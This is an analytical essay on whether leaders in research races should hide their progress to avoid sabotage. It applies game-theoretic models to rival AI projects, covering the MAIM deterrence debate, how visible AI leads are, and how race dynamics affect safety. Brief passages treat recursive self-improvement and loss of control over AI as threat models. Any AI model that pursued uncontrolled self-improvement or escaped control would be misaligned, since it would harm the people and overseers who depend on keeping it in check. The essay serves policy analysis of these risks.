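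Sharing has the opposite effect on effort when the prize is worth the same to both firms but each knows only part of what determines its value, such as demand for a new product. If both share, they compete until they have spent the prize's whole expected value, leaving them no profit. Neither firm would agree to share, but a government that valued the research enough might want to require it.

In this model the rival can adjust its spending freely after learning how strong the other firm is. Announcing strength looks better when the rival must first decide whether to equip itself for the contest. Paarporn and Brown (2022), in *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, studied two players who divide their resources among several battlefields. One player's budget is hidden from the other, who decides how much to invest after receiving a signal about it.

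Suppose the first player's budget is equally likely to be 120 or 50, and that the other player stays out if it expects the budget to be at least 100 on average. Without a signal, the other player expects 85 and competes. If the first player always told the truth, the other would stay out half the time. According to Paarporn and Brown's formula, the first player does best by signalling strength always when its budget is 120 and 40 per cent of the time when it is 50. A signal of strength then implies an average budget of exactly 100, and the other player stays out 70 per cent of the time. In some cases, the best signalling rule nearly doubles the first player's payoff.

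This works only if the first player can commit to the rule before learning its own budget. Otherwise, it would always signal strength, and the other player would learn nothing from the signal. Paarporn and Brown also assume that a strong player always signals strength, because a competitor wouldn't want to look weaker than it is. Ishida's able employee, however, does want to look weaker. Looking strong is an advantage when a discouraged rival stops investing, but it can be a disadvantage if the rival can turn to sabotage instead.

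### Announcements in innovation races

Firms in a research race face a similar choice each time they make an interim breakthrough. Announcing it may discourage a rival, but it may also teach the rival something. Patent applicants have this choice in many countries, where an application stays secret for at least 18 months after filing unless the applicant announces it sooner. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Angenendt, Ganglmair and Oh, 2021) models an applicant that weighs the short-run value of secrecy against the chance of deterring a rival's research in the long run.

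*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage race in which firms can choose whether to reveal that they have finished the first stage. It predicts that they will do so only if they finish it soon after the start, and that no firm will disclose after a certain time. A rival watching for announcements may therefore hear nothing later in the race, when a lead could matter most.

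*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) found that firms may keep an interim discovery secret if the reward for winning the race is very large. Strong prior-use rights, which let a firm keep using an invention that a rival later patents, have the same effect because they make secrecy safer. This secrecy slows innovation, since others can't build on the discovery. The model doesn't include sabotage, but a larger prize also encourages sabotage, which could give a leader a second reason to stay silent.

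Announcing a breakthrough may make a rival hurry to finish with the technology it already has, rather than give up. In the version of Kim and Poggi's model where everyone can see which technologies each firm has, a firm responds to a rival's discovery by shifting resources from looking for a better technology to finishing the product.

### Attracting money and staff

A leader may also want people outside the contest to know that it is ahead. Investors are unlikely to pay extra for a lead they can't see, and talented researchers may prefer to join the firm that looks most likely to win. Ishida notes that employees may work harder for a promotion that other employers can observe, because the promotion shows their ability.

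The gains from hiding show roughly how much this attention has to be worth. In the three-player game, announcing a one-step lead lowers Ann's payoff by 57.5, so she should do it only if outsiders would reward her by more than that. For a two-step lead, the reward has to exceed 38.3, and for a three-step lead, any reward is enough. Firms that are narrowly ahead should therefore be the most reluctant to announce their lead, unless they badly need money or staff.

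A firm that announces its lead to raise money might use that money to turn a one-step lead into a three-step lead, so the announcement could protect it in the end. But if the money took a year to arrive and rivals could attack next week, they would still have time to erase the lead.

Ann could also show her results in confidence to a prospective employer, and a firm could do the same with an investor. Each would keep much of the benefit of a public announcement while telling fewer people. Telling an investor is riskier if the investor also backs a rival, or if rivals can guess from the size of the investment what the investor saw.

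### When silence gives the leader away

Secrecy works in the table above because Ben and Cara believe that everyone is level. They might not believe this for long if they reason about Ann's silence. Unravelling, which earlier made a manager's silence look like a sign of a wide gap, can also expose a silent leader.

Suppose a large group of contestants have each made 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps of progress, and all five amounts are equally common. Rivals can't see anyone's progress, but each contestant can prove her own. Rivals sabotage each contestant, doing one unit of damage for every step they think she has made.

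If everybody stays silent, rivals assume that each contestant has made the average amount of progress, 2 steps, and everybody suffers 2 units of damage. Contestants who have made 0 or 1 steps would suffer less if they proved it, so they do. Those who are still silent have then made 3 steps on average, so contestants with 2 steps also want to disclose their progress. That raises the average to 3.5, and those with 3 steps disclose too. Only the leaders remain silent, and everyone can infer from their silence how far ahead they are.

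In the usual version of this argument, firms with excellent results are the first to show them to investors, so investors suspect that a firm that shows nothing has weak results. The threat of sabotage reverses this order, because competitors who are behind can make themselves less likely targets by showing that they are behind. The leader can't copy them, since she has no evidence that she is behind.

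Several things can stop the process before it reaches the leader. The table shows the effect of three of them in the same example.

| Conditions | Who proves their progress | Average progress of those who stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can prove it for free | Contestants with 0 to 3 steps | 4 |
| Proof costs 1.2 units | Contestants with 0 or 1 step | 3 |
| Half of all contestants can't prove anything | Contestants with 0 to 2 steps who are able to | About 2.4 |
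| Nobody can prove anything | Nobody | 2 |

When a contestant loses 1.2 units by proving her progress, one with 2 steps would lose 3.2 in total by disclosing and 3 by staying silent. She therefore stays silent, which lets the leaders conceal their lead by staying silent too. Another outcome is also possible. If everyone expected contestants with 2 steps to disclose, silence would suggest more progress and draw more sabotage, so they would disclose. Those with 3 steps would still stay silent alongside the leaders.

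When half the contestants can't prove their progress, perhaps because they have promised a client confidentiality, silence is no longer a reliable sign of success. A leader with 4 steps then suffers only about 2.4 units of damage. Contestants may also choose to stay silent. If Ben is looking for a job elsewhere, he won't want to prove that he is behind. Likewise, a firm that is trying to raise money won't want to show investors that it is behind, and its silence can help hide a rival's lead.

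Being behind is also harder to prove than being ahead. Ann can show a signed contract, but Ben can't easily show that he doesn't have one. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) includes a version in which people can discard a discovery as soon as they make it, and the others can't tell whether they made one. Even a complete record of Ben's results may not prove that he is behind. In Ishida's model, a modest result can come from an able employee who made little effort.

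If claims can't be verified, any competitor can say it is behind, and rivals have no reason to believe it. Credibility also matters to regulators. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (2025) concludes that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when firms can make credible voluntary statements. When they can't, regulators have to choose between encouraging innovation and helping firms learn from one another.

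Beliefs about silence can also differ between contests that are otherwise identical. Kovenock and colleagues considered a version of their model in which firms learn their own values before deciding whether to share them, and can back up what they share with hard evidence. In one equilibrium, neither firm ever discloses anything, and neither treats silence as suspicious. In another, both always disclose, because each expects that silence would make its rival compete very aggressively. Unravelling is therefore possible in their model but not inevitable. The equilibrium with full disclosure is also fragile, because each firm would do just as well by staying silent and facing that aggressive rival.

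Ann can't be sure how her rivals will interpret her silence. She is safer if she has never discussed her progress than if she reported it every month and then stopped.

### Sabotage on suspicion

Ben may attack Ann even if he doesn't know whether she is ahead, because he can't rule it out, much as a government might attack a country it suspects of secretly building a weapon.

Suppose Ann and Ben are competing for a prize worth 100, and Ann may be close to signing a client who would make her very likely to win. If she is close, Ben's chance of winning falls to 10 per cent unless he sabotages her, which would cost him 10 and bring his chance back to 50 per cent. If she isn't close, he has a 50 per cent chance anyway and sabotage gains him nothing.

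If Ben can see Ann's progress, he sabotages her only when she is close. If he can't, he sabotages her whenever the probability that she is close is above 25 per cent, because sabotage takes 10 from his payoff and adds 40 only if she is close. The table shows how often he sabotages her in each case.

| Probability that Ann is close | Ben can see her progress | Ben can't see her progress |
|---|---|---|
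| 20% | Attacks in 20% of contests | Never attacks |
| 30% | Attacks in 30% of contests | Always attacks |

Secrecy thus protects Ann completely when Ben thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she leads, but not at all when he thinks the chance is 30 per cent. In 70 per cent of the contests at the 30 per cent level, Ben attacks Ann even though she has no lead. She would have done better in those contests to show him her diary. But if she shows it whenever she has no lead, he can infer from a refusal that she has one.

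Hiding results can also make a rival more suspicious, because it encourages hard work. Suppose Ann comes close to signing the client 20 per cent of the time if she coasts and 30 per cent if she works hard. When Ben can't see her progress, he has to guess how hard she is working. If he knows that secrecy removes her reason to coast, he will put the probability that she is close at 30 per cent and attack. Ann may still work hard, since Ben can't see her effort and coasting wouldn't stop the attack.

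In a larger contest, suspicion is spread across more contestants. If exactly one of Ben's nine rivals is close to winning and he has no idea which, each has about an 11 per cent chance of being that rival. By the same calculation, it isn't worth paying 10 to attack any one of them. A contestant with a strong reputation has less of this protection. If Ben thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Ann is the one close to winning, he will attack her, even though it is probably someone else.

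Ben's willingness to wait also depends on whether he expects to learn the truth in time. If Ann plans to hide her lead until he can no longer do anything about it, Ben can foresee this and gains nothing by waiting for better information. He may attack early, on weak evidence, while an attack could still make a difference.

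## Whether the argument applies to rival AI projects

The strongest claim that a lead in AI invites sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that looks close to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

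MAIM resembles the standstill in Gürtler and Münster's game, where nobody dares to get ahead because rivals can see a lead and cancel it. An employer loses output in such a standstill, but Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to hold back, because they think a race to superintelligence could end in war, domination by one state or loss of control over the AI itself. They therefore treat the ability of rivals to see and cancel a lead as a safeguard.

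### The premises and the objections

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The premises are that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that China takes action that delays American development by at least six months, and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70 per cent and each of the others about 60 per cent if the earlier ones hold, so the probability of all three is about 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, and raising each to 80 per cent would roughly double the result, to 51 per cent.

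Hendrycks and Khoja support the first premise in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons that overcome even nuclear deterrence. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it may be that no country ever gets far enough ahead. They say China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, could probably steal American models, and could protect its nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a gap of a few months into an overwhelming lead.

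The second premise requires China to know when to act. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives its author's views rather than the institute's, argues that there is no clear moment to act because AI takes over research gradually, so a state can keep making small advances, none of which would justify an attack. If the red line is fully automated research, a rival may have very little time left once the leader crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can also deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would recognise a nationwide blackout, while experts could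 disagree for months about whether research had become fully automated.

The third premise depends on what sabotage can achieve. According to the MIRI essay, sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it, and a delay would probably not deter a state that believes its survival depends on winning. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute: a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is attacked, so it may as well carry on.

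Suppose, for illustration, that two states are level, and that each values dominance at 100, parity at 80 and subjection to the other at 0. An attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 40, including the risk of retaliation. A state would not attack a level rival, because moving from parity to dominance gains it only 20, but it would attack a leader, because moving from subjection to parity gains it 80. A state that races ahead can therefore expect an attack that returns it to parity, so it has no reason to race.

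If parity were worth only 50, either attack would gain 50, and the two states would attack each other even when level. MAIM therefore works only if both states are fairly content with parity. The MIRI essay doubts that they are, because China wants to match or surpass the United States and the United States wants to stay ahead.

The threat also weakens quickly if attacks can fail. Suppose an attack on a leader works three times out of four. The attacker still gains 60 on average, so attacking remains worthwhile. But the state that races can now expect 85, more than the 80 it gets from parity, so it will race unless racing costs more than 5. The attacker could make up the difference by threatening wider punishment, but that would raise the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money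 protecting its project and might choose less alarming methods.

### One prize or many gains

Gürtler and Münster assumed a single prize, but critics of MAIM often deny that AI offers one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. People would still have to test discoveries and build factories, so no single moment would give one country control over the rest. Similarly, according to Lawfare, military technology has usually spread quickly to other countries able to build it, so a temporary lead has brought little reward. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to put AI to use throughout the economy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also calls it a marathon, in which countries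 accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

If they are right, winning matters less and the motive for sabotage is weaker. But Mazarr accepts that states might still attack if they wrongly expected a sudden and decisive advantage. He sees little sign of that expectation so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest.

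Companies can share a market, so finishing second is still worth something. The prize would be more like the one in Gürtler and Münster's model if the first company to automate its research could keep its lead permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage".

Contestants with no chance of winning also have different incentives in the tournament than under MAIM. In Gürtler and Münster's game, Cara stops attacking once she is too far behind, because she doesn't care which rival wins. A state may care a great deal which rival becomes dominant, or whether anyone does. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. In the example above, a state with no hope of leading would still give up 40 to avoid losing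 80. A leading AI project therefore isn't necessarily safer when a rival can no longer win.

A state that fears someone will lose control of a superintelligence has a reason to attack the most reckless project, even if that project is in second or third place.

### Two states, several companies

The standstill in the tournament also requires at least three players. With only two, both work and attack throughout. Discussions of MAIM usually involve only the United States and China, so the two-player version is the closer match. The MIRI essay reports something similar from tabletop exercises in which people play governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. A few games with invented scenarios are weak evidence, but they suggest that sabotage might slow a race without stopping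 it.

MAIM can produce restraint between two states because, unlike in the tournament, an attacker loses much more than 5 per cent of the prize, and parity is worth more than an even chance of dominance. These two conditions kept level states from attacking each other in the example, but they don't guarantee peace. If each state expects the other to attack, each gains 80 by attacking too, because staying passive leads to subjection. Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

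The race has more contestants if one counts companies instead of countries. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, counts at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. A foreign state would therefore have a choice of targets, as Ben does. But it would care about the United States' lead, and crippling one company might only move that lead to another American company. An attack on something all the companies rely on would slow them all, and their ranking would then make little difference.

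Third countries might also leave the sabotage to someone else. If Russia expected China to sabotage an American project, Russia could benefit without taking the risk, as in Konrad's argument about sabotage. China could reason the same way about Russia, so a project that several states want to stop may survive because each waits for another to act.

### Keeping the leader within reach

Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could disrupt any leading AI project today, because its computing power sits in large, visible data centres, it depends on a fragile supply of chips, and security at most AI companies is lax. Mazarr disagrees, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The MIRI essay notes that developers could resume from an earlier version of a damaged model. It adds that Stuxnet,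 the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have.

Sabotage can cancel a project's lead without destroying the project. Wildeford and Delaney estimated the American lead at about six months, which is also the shortest delay that Delaney counts as successful sabotage. One such delay would let China catch up, as long as it kept working and suffered no sabotage itself.

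Recursive self-improvement could change this even if the lead remained six months. Suppose the leader automates its research and starts making ten years of ordinary progress each year. When its rival reaches the same point six months later, the gap has grown from half a year of ordinary progress to five years. Interrupting the leader's work for six months would still let the rival catch up, if the rival could then advance just as fast. But the leader might use its five-year advantage to prevent the interruption. Mazarr makes this objection to MAIM, arguing that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it can stop the attack. Delaney adds that China has less computing power and might not keep up even with the same models.

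If recursive self-improvement leads quickly to superintelligence, rivals may be able to sabotage the leader only for a limited time, which gives them a reason to attack early and the leader a reason to hurry. This would be a case that Gürtler and Münster left open, in which a contestant can get beyond the reach of sabotage with considerable effort. The standstill in their tournament model therefore wouldn't necessarily apply to the AI race.

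MAIM's supporters therefore want states to keep their projects vulnerable and to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and to promise not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that the country can withstand the transition without having to win a race.

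Protecting against only some forms of sabotage could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security and surveillance prevented covert sabotage and cyberattacks, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. A rival without these more limited options would have to choose between a military attack and accepting the other side's lead.

### What rivals can see

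Rivals need to know both which AI project leads and how close it is to a dangerous threshold. Several channels provide part of this information.

| Channel | What rivals can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Released models and benchmarks (standard tests) | Who has the strongest public model | What companies have not released |
| Companies' measures of internal automation | How much research AI does at one company | How that company compares with others |
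| Results from unreleased models | That a company has abilities it doesn't sell | Whether rivals have them too |
| Estimates of data-centre capacity | Where computing power is concentrated | What the owners use it for |
| Espionage | Plans, methods and private test results | Whether the information is complete or false |

Companies' measures of automation are the most relevant to MAIM, because fully automated AI research is a proposed red line under it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure. A foreign government could take the figure as a sign that a recursion was getting closer, but it couldn't check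 the figure from outside.

OpenAI published a different kind of measure that month. In *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies' disclosures show rivals that automation is advancing, but they don't show which company is ahead, because one measures a share of research work and the other measures the length of a task.

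Results can reveal the strength of a model that nobody outside the company can use. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model and warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are evidence of a capability that rankings of public models miss, though only in mathematics. Another company could have an equally strong model that it hasn't mentioned.

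Data centres are harder to hide. In September, the research institute Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 first among those in operation, at about 946 megawatts. However, capacity is an imperfect guide to progress. The AI Frontiers essay gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and fear a breakthrough, when China is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Judging by capacity can also lead officials to underestimate a rival. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American rivals.

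Espionage could fill some of these gaps, but not equally for both sides. Delaney expects American companies' security to be too weak to stop China from following their technical work. According to the AI Frontiers essay, American spies have a harder job in China, where leading companies have close ties to the state, although many of those companies release models that anyone can inspect. An American lead may therefore be easier to see than a Chinese one, and so more exposed to sabotage.

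Better information may not reassure the leader. Spies who can measure a project's progress may also be able to steal its methods, so the leader can't easily tell whether a rival is watching for danger or trying to catch up. The AI Frontiers essay adds that a state has reason to spread false reports that understate its progress. A rival that discovers the deception may put less trust in later evidence of restraint.

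In the two-state example, a state that can't see whether its rival leads should attack once it puts the chance above one-third. At that threshold, it would be attacking a rival that was only level two times out of three. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a mistaken attack, but they blame the race for that danger rather than MAIM, which would introduce inspections to reduce it. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond when a rival crosses a red line if it needs inspections to detect the crossing.

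### A public lead that keeps changing

Public rankings are the easiest channel to follow, but they may not identify anyone worth attacking. According to Epoch AI's records, the lead in public AI capability changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Ann's lead in the tournament lasts long enough for her rivals to act on it, but a state that spent six months preparing to sabotage the public leader in AI could easily find that another project was now ahead.

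Frequent changes in which company has the best public model don't prove that the private lead is changing too. Suppose that two companies improve at the same steady rate, with the first always one month ahead. Each releases its best model every four months, the first in months 0, 4 and 8 and the second in months 2, 6 and 10. The second company's month 2 model is one month of progress ahead of the first company's month 0 model, so the second company takes the public lead. The first company regains it in month 4 and loses it again in month 6, and the public lead keeps changing every two months although the first company is always ahead in private.

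A company that delays its releases can also keep a growing private lead while others top the public rankings. Such a lead is a more stable target, but rivals have to discover it first. Internal measures and results from unreleased models therefore reveal more than another high benchmark score, because they could show a lead that will still exist when an attack is ready.

America's lead over China may also be steadier than any one company's lead. If the top position mostly passes from one American company to another, each change leaves China just as far behind. These changes then protect individual companies from being singled out, but do little to reassure a state that fears American dominance.

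### What the tournament leaves out

In Gürtler and Münster's game, an attack has a fixed cost and the target can't retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In the two-state example, a threat that raised the expected cost of an attack above 80 would protect a leader completely, however easy its project was to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, because sabotage works by disabling the project. That explains how a saboteur can deter the leader, but it leaves open whether the leader could prevent the sabotage by threatening to retaliate.

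The threat of retaliation also depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. A state that expected to remain anonymous would face a lower cost of attacking, and in the example a cost below 20 would lead it to attack even a level rival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage deters even if no one can trace it. But they also want small early attacks to signal that a state has crossed a red line, and an anonymous attack can't show whose red line it was.

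Alliances change who benefits from sabotage. In the tournament, every rival gains when the leader loses ground. An American ally, however, might prefer an American lead and help protect it. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect even allies to worry if a recursion could escape control. An ally that hosts the leader's data centres may also suffer attacks meant for the leader.

Finally, an attack in the tournament sets its victim back exactly one step, so a three-step lead is safe against two rivals. If each attack set its victim back five steps, Ann would need a lead of eleven. Larger attacks therefore threaten leads that would otherwise be safe. They can also do harm outside the contest, and a war between nuclear powers could leave every contestant worse off than losing the race would. The tournament has no such outcome, so we can't use it to judge whether deterring a leader is worth the risk.

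### Attacks on AI infrastructure so far

As of October 2026, no state is publicly documented to have sabotaged an AI project because it was ahead. Covert sabotage might leave no public record, but the absence still counts somewhat against the view that states already behave as MAIM predicts. The MIRI essay raises the question of why nothing beyond export controls is visible yet. One possible answer, from Mazarr, is that neither the American nor the Chinese government believes a decisive moment is near.

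The closest case is Iran's attack on American-owned data centres during the 2026 Iran war. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, Iran launched the drones the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. These were general cloud-computing sites, and the attack disrupted banking apps and other businesses' services. More than six months later, much of the damaged capacity was still offline.

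Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) connects Iran's attacks to the American military's use of such facilities. Iran doesn't appear to have chosen the sites because of anyone's position in an AI race. In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as possible targets, including American technology firms and G42, an Emirati AI company. A company could be on such a list regardless of its rank in AI. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and investors in the region that support AI companies "aiding invasions".

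The strikes do show that a state at war will attack large computing sites, and that the damage can last for months. They also prompted discussion of measures that would make future projects harder to attack. Hindustan Times reports that Emirati officials have discussed underground data centres and drone defences, and EnterpriseAM reports that the country may spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus over several locations.

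## Safety transparency and the exposure of the leading project

If the companies developing advanced AI want to coordinate on safety, they have to tell one another, or at least a regulator, something about what their systems can do. The same information may show a saboteur which company to attack. The worry amounts to a short argument:

1. Coordinating on safety requires knowing what each project can do.
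2. Knowing what each project can do shows who leads.
3. A revealed leader, meaning one whose rivals know that it is ahead, attracts sabotage.
4. Safety transparency therefore endangers the leader and gives it a reason to hide its progress.

### How far the argument holds

Some agreements need less information than the argument assumes. Three companies might agree that none will let a model run AI research unsupervised until outside testers have approved its safeguards. Each company then needs to know whether its rivals have that approval, but not how good their models are. An agreement to slow down requires more information, because a company that is ahead and one that is behind won't readily accept the same limits. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable,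 the pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides, so both need to know roughly how large it is.

Safety information doesn't always reveal which company leads. A company can explain how it tests its models for deception without saying how capable its best model is. If rivals already know who leads, from public benchmarks or from spies, confirming it in a safety report adds little danger.

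Laboratory experiments and evidence from sports support the claim that revealing the leader of a race attracts sabotage well, but no state is publicly known to have sabotaged an AI project because it was ahead. A regulator has no reason to attack the leader, so disclosing progress to it is dangerous only if the information leaks.

Transparency could still be worthwhile even if it made sabotage of the leader more likely, because a company might accept that risk in return for learning that a rival was about to do something reckless. The value of this trade depends on how the information affects safety. In some models, it can make a race less safe even when sabotage is impossible.

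### When teams know each other's capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so it can raise its score by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

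A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

With two teams, the equilibrium levels of safety are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- If nobody knows any capability, including their own, both choose μ/2*e*.
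- If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(1 + *e*).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability.

The table shows the probability of disaster, newly calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
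| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader limits its safety level to 0.3, because if it took more care, the other team would cut corners and overtake it. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams create the danger by taking large risks because they expect to be behind. A weak team wins only if the other is weak too, which soon becomes rare as μ, the width of the capability range, increases. The chance that both teams are below 1 is 25 per cent when μ is 2 and about 6 per cent when μ is 4. The chance that they are within 1 of each other falls more slowly, from 75 to 44 per cent.

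Total ignorance is the safest case in every row, but it isn't a realistic policy because a company can hardly avoid finding out what its own models can do. The practical choice is between private and public information, the last two columns. Public information is safer when enmity is low and capability varies little between teams. Otherwise, private information is at least as safe.

More competitors make the public race more dangerous. With full enmity and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore any agreement to be careful, though their model leaves this out.

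### How much a small lead matters

In that model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and if their capabilities minus their safety levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

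Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 1, an advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning and an advantage of 0.5 gives it 62 per cent. When *m* is 6, the same advantages give it chances of 65 and 95 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, this happens when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that a state in a close race gains little by cutting corners. With public information, both states can see that the race is close, so both become much more careful. With private information, a state that thinks it is weak has less reason to change its behaviour as luck becomes more important, so the risk falls more slowly.

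The paper illustrates this with one historical case for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its missile production without showing what it had. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States quickly built its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this buildup. With Sputnik in 1957, public information had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after the launch showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead.

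These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. In the missile case, the risk was a large arms build-up rather than neglected safety, and the Soviet Union had misled its rival, not just kept quiet.

The decisiveness of the AI race is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology extends an existing one. They describe the race for the atomic bomb as moving from low to high decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it was spending far more to build one first. If AI developers are now similarly confident about what further investment will bring, publishing capabilities is more dangerous than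 it was when they could only guess.

In the paper's basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions also matter, perhaps because the loser runs dangerous tests of its own, both sides take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. With full enmity and no information about capabilities, safety falls by half when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. Transparency that covers only the leading AI company would therefore miss part of the danger.

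### What happens to safety when a leader loses its lead

Neither model includes sabotage, but the formula for public capabilities shows why an attack on the leader might harm everyone. With full enmity, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5. If an attack cuts the lead to 0.1 before the teams choose their precautions, and both teams can see the smaller lead, safety falls to 0.1 and the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

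Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gives practical reasons why a lead can help safety. A developer may need to finish most of an AI system before it can build the controls for it. If that takes six months, only a developer with at least a six-month lead can do the work without falling behind someone less careful. Safe systems may also be slower or less capable than unsafe ones, and a developer with only a small lead would lose it by accepting that disadvantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the trailing one doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Sabotage that lets it catch up would remove that restraint.

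All this assumes that a leader would use its lead to work on safety. It might instead use the time to get further ahead. An attack would then do less harm to safety and might even stop something dangerous, which is what supporters of deterrence by sabotage hope for.

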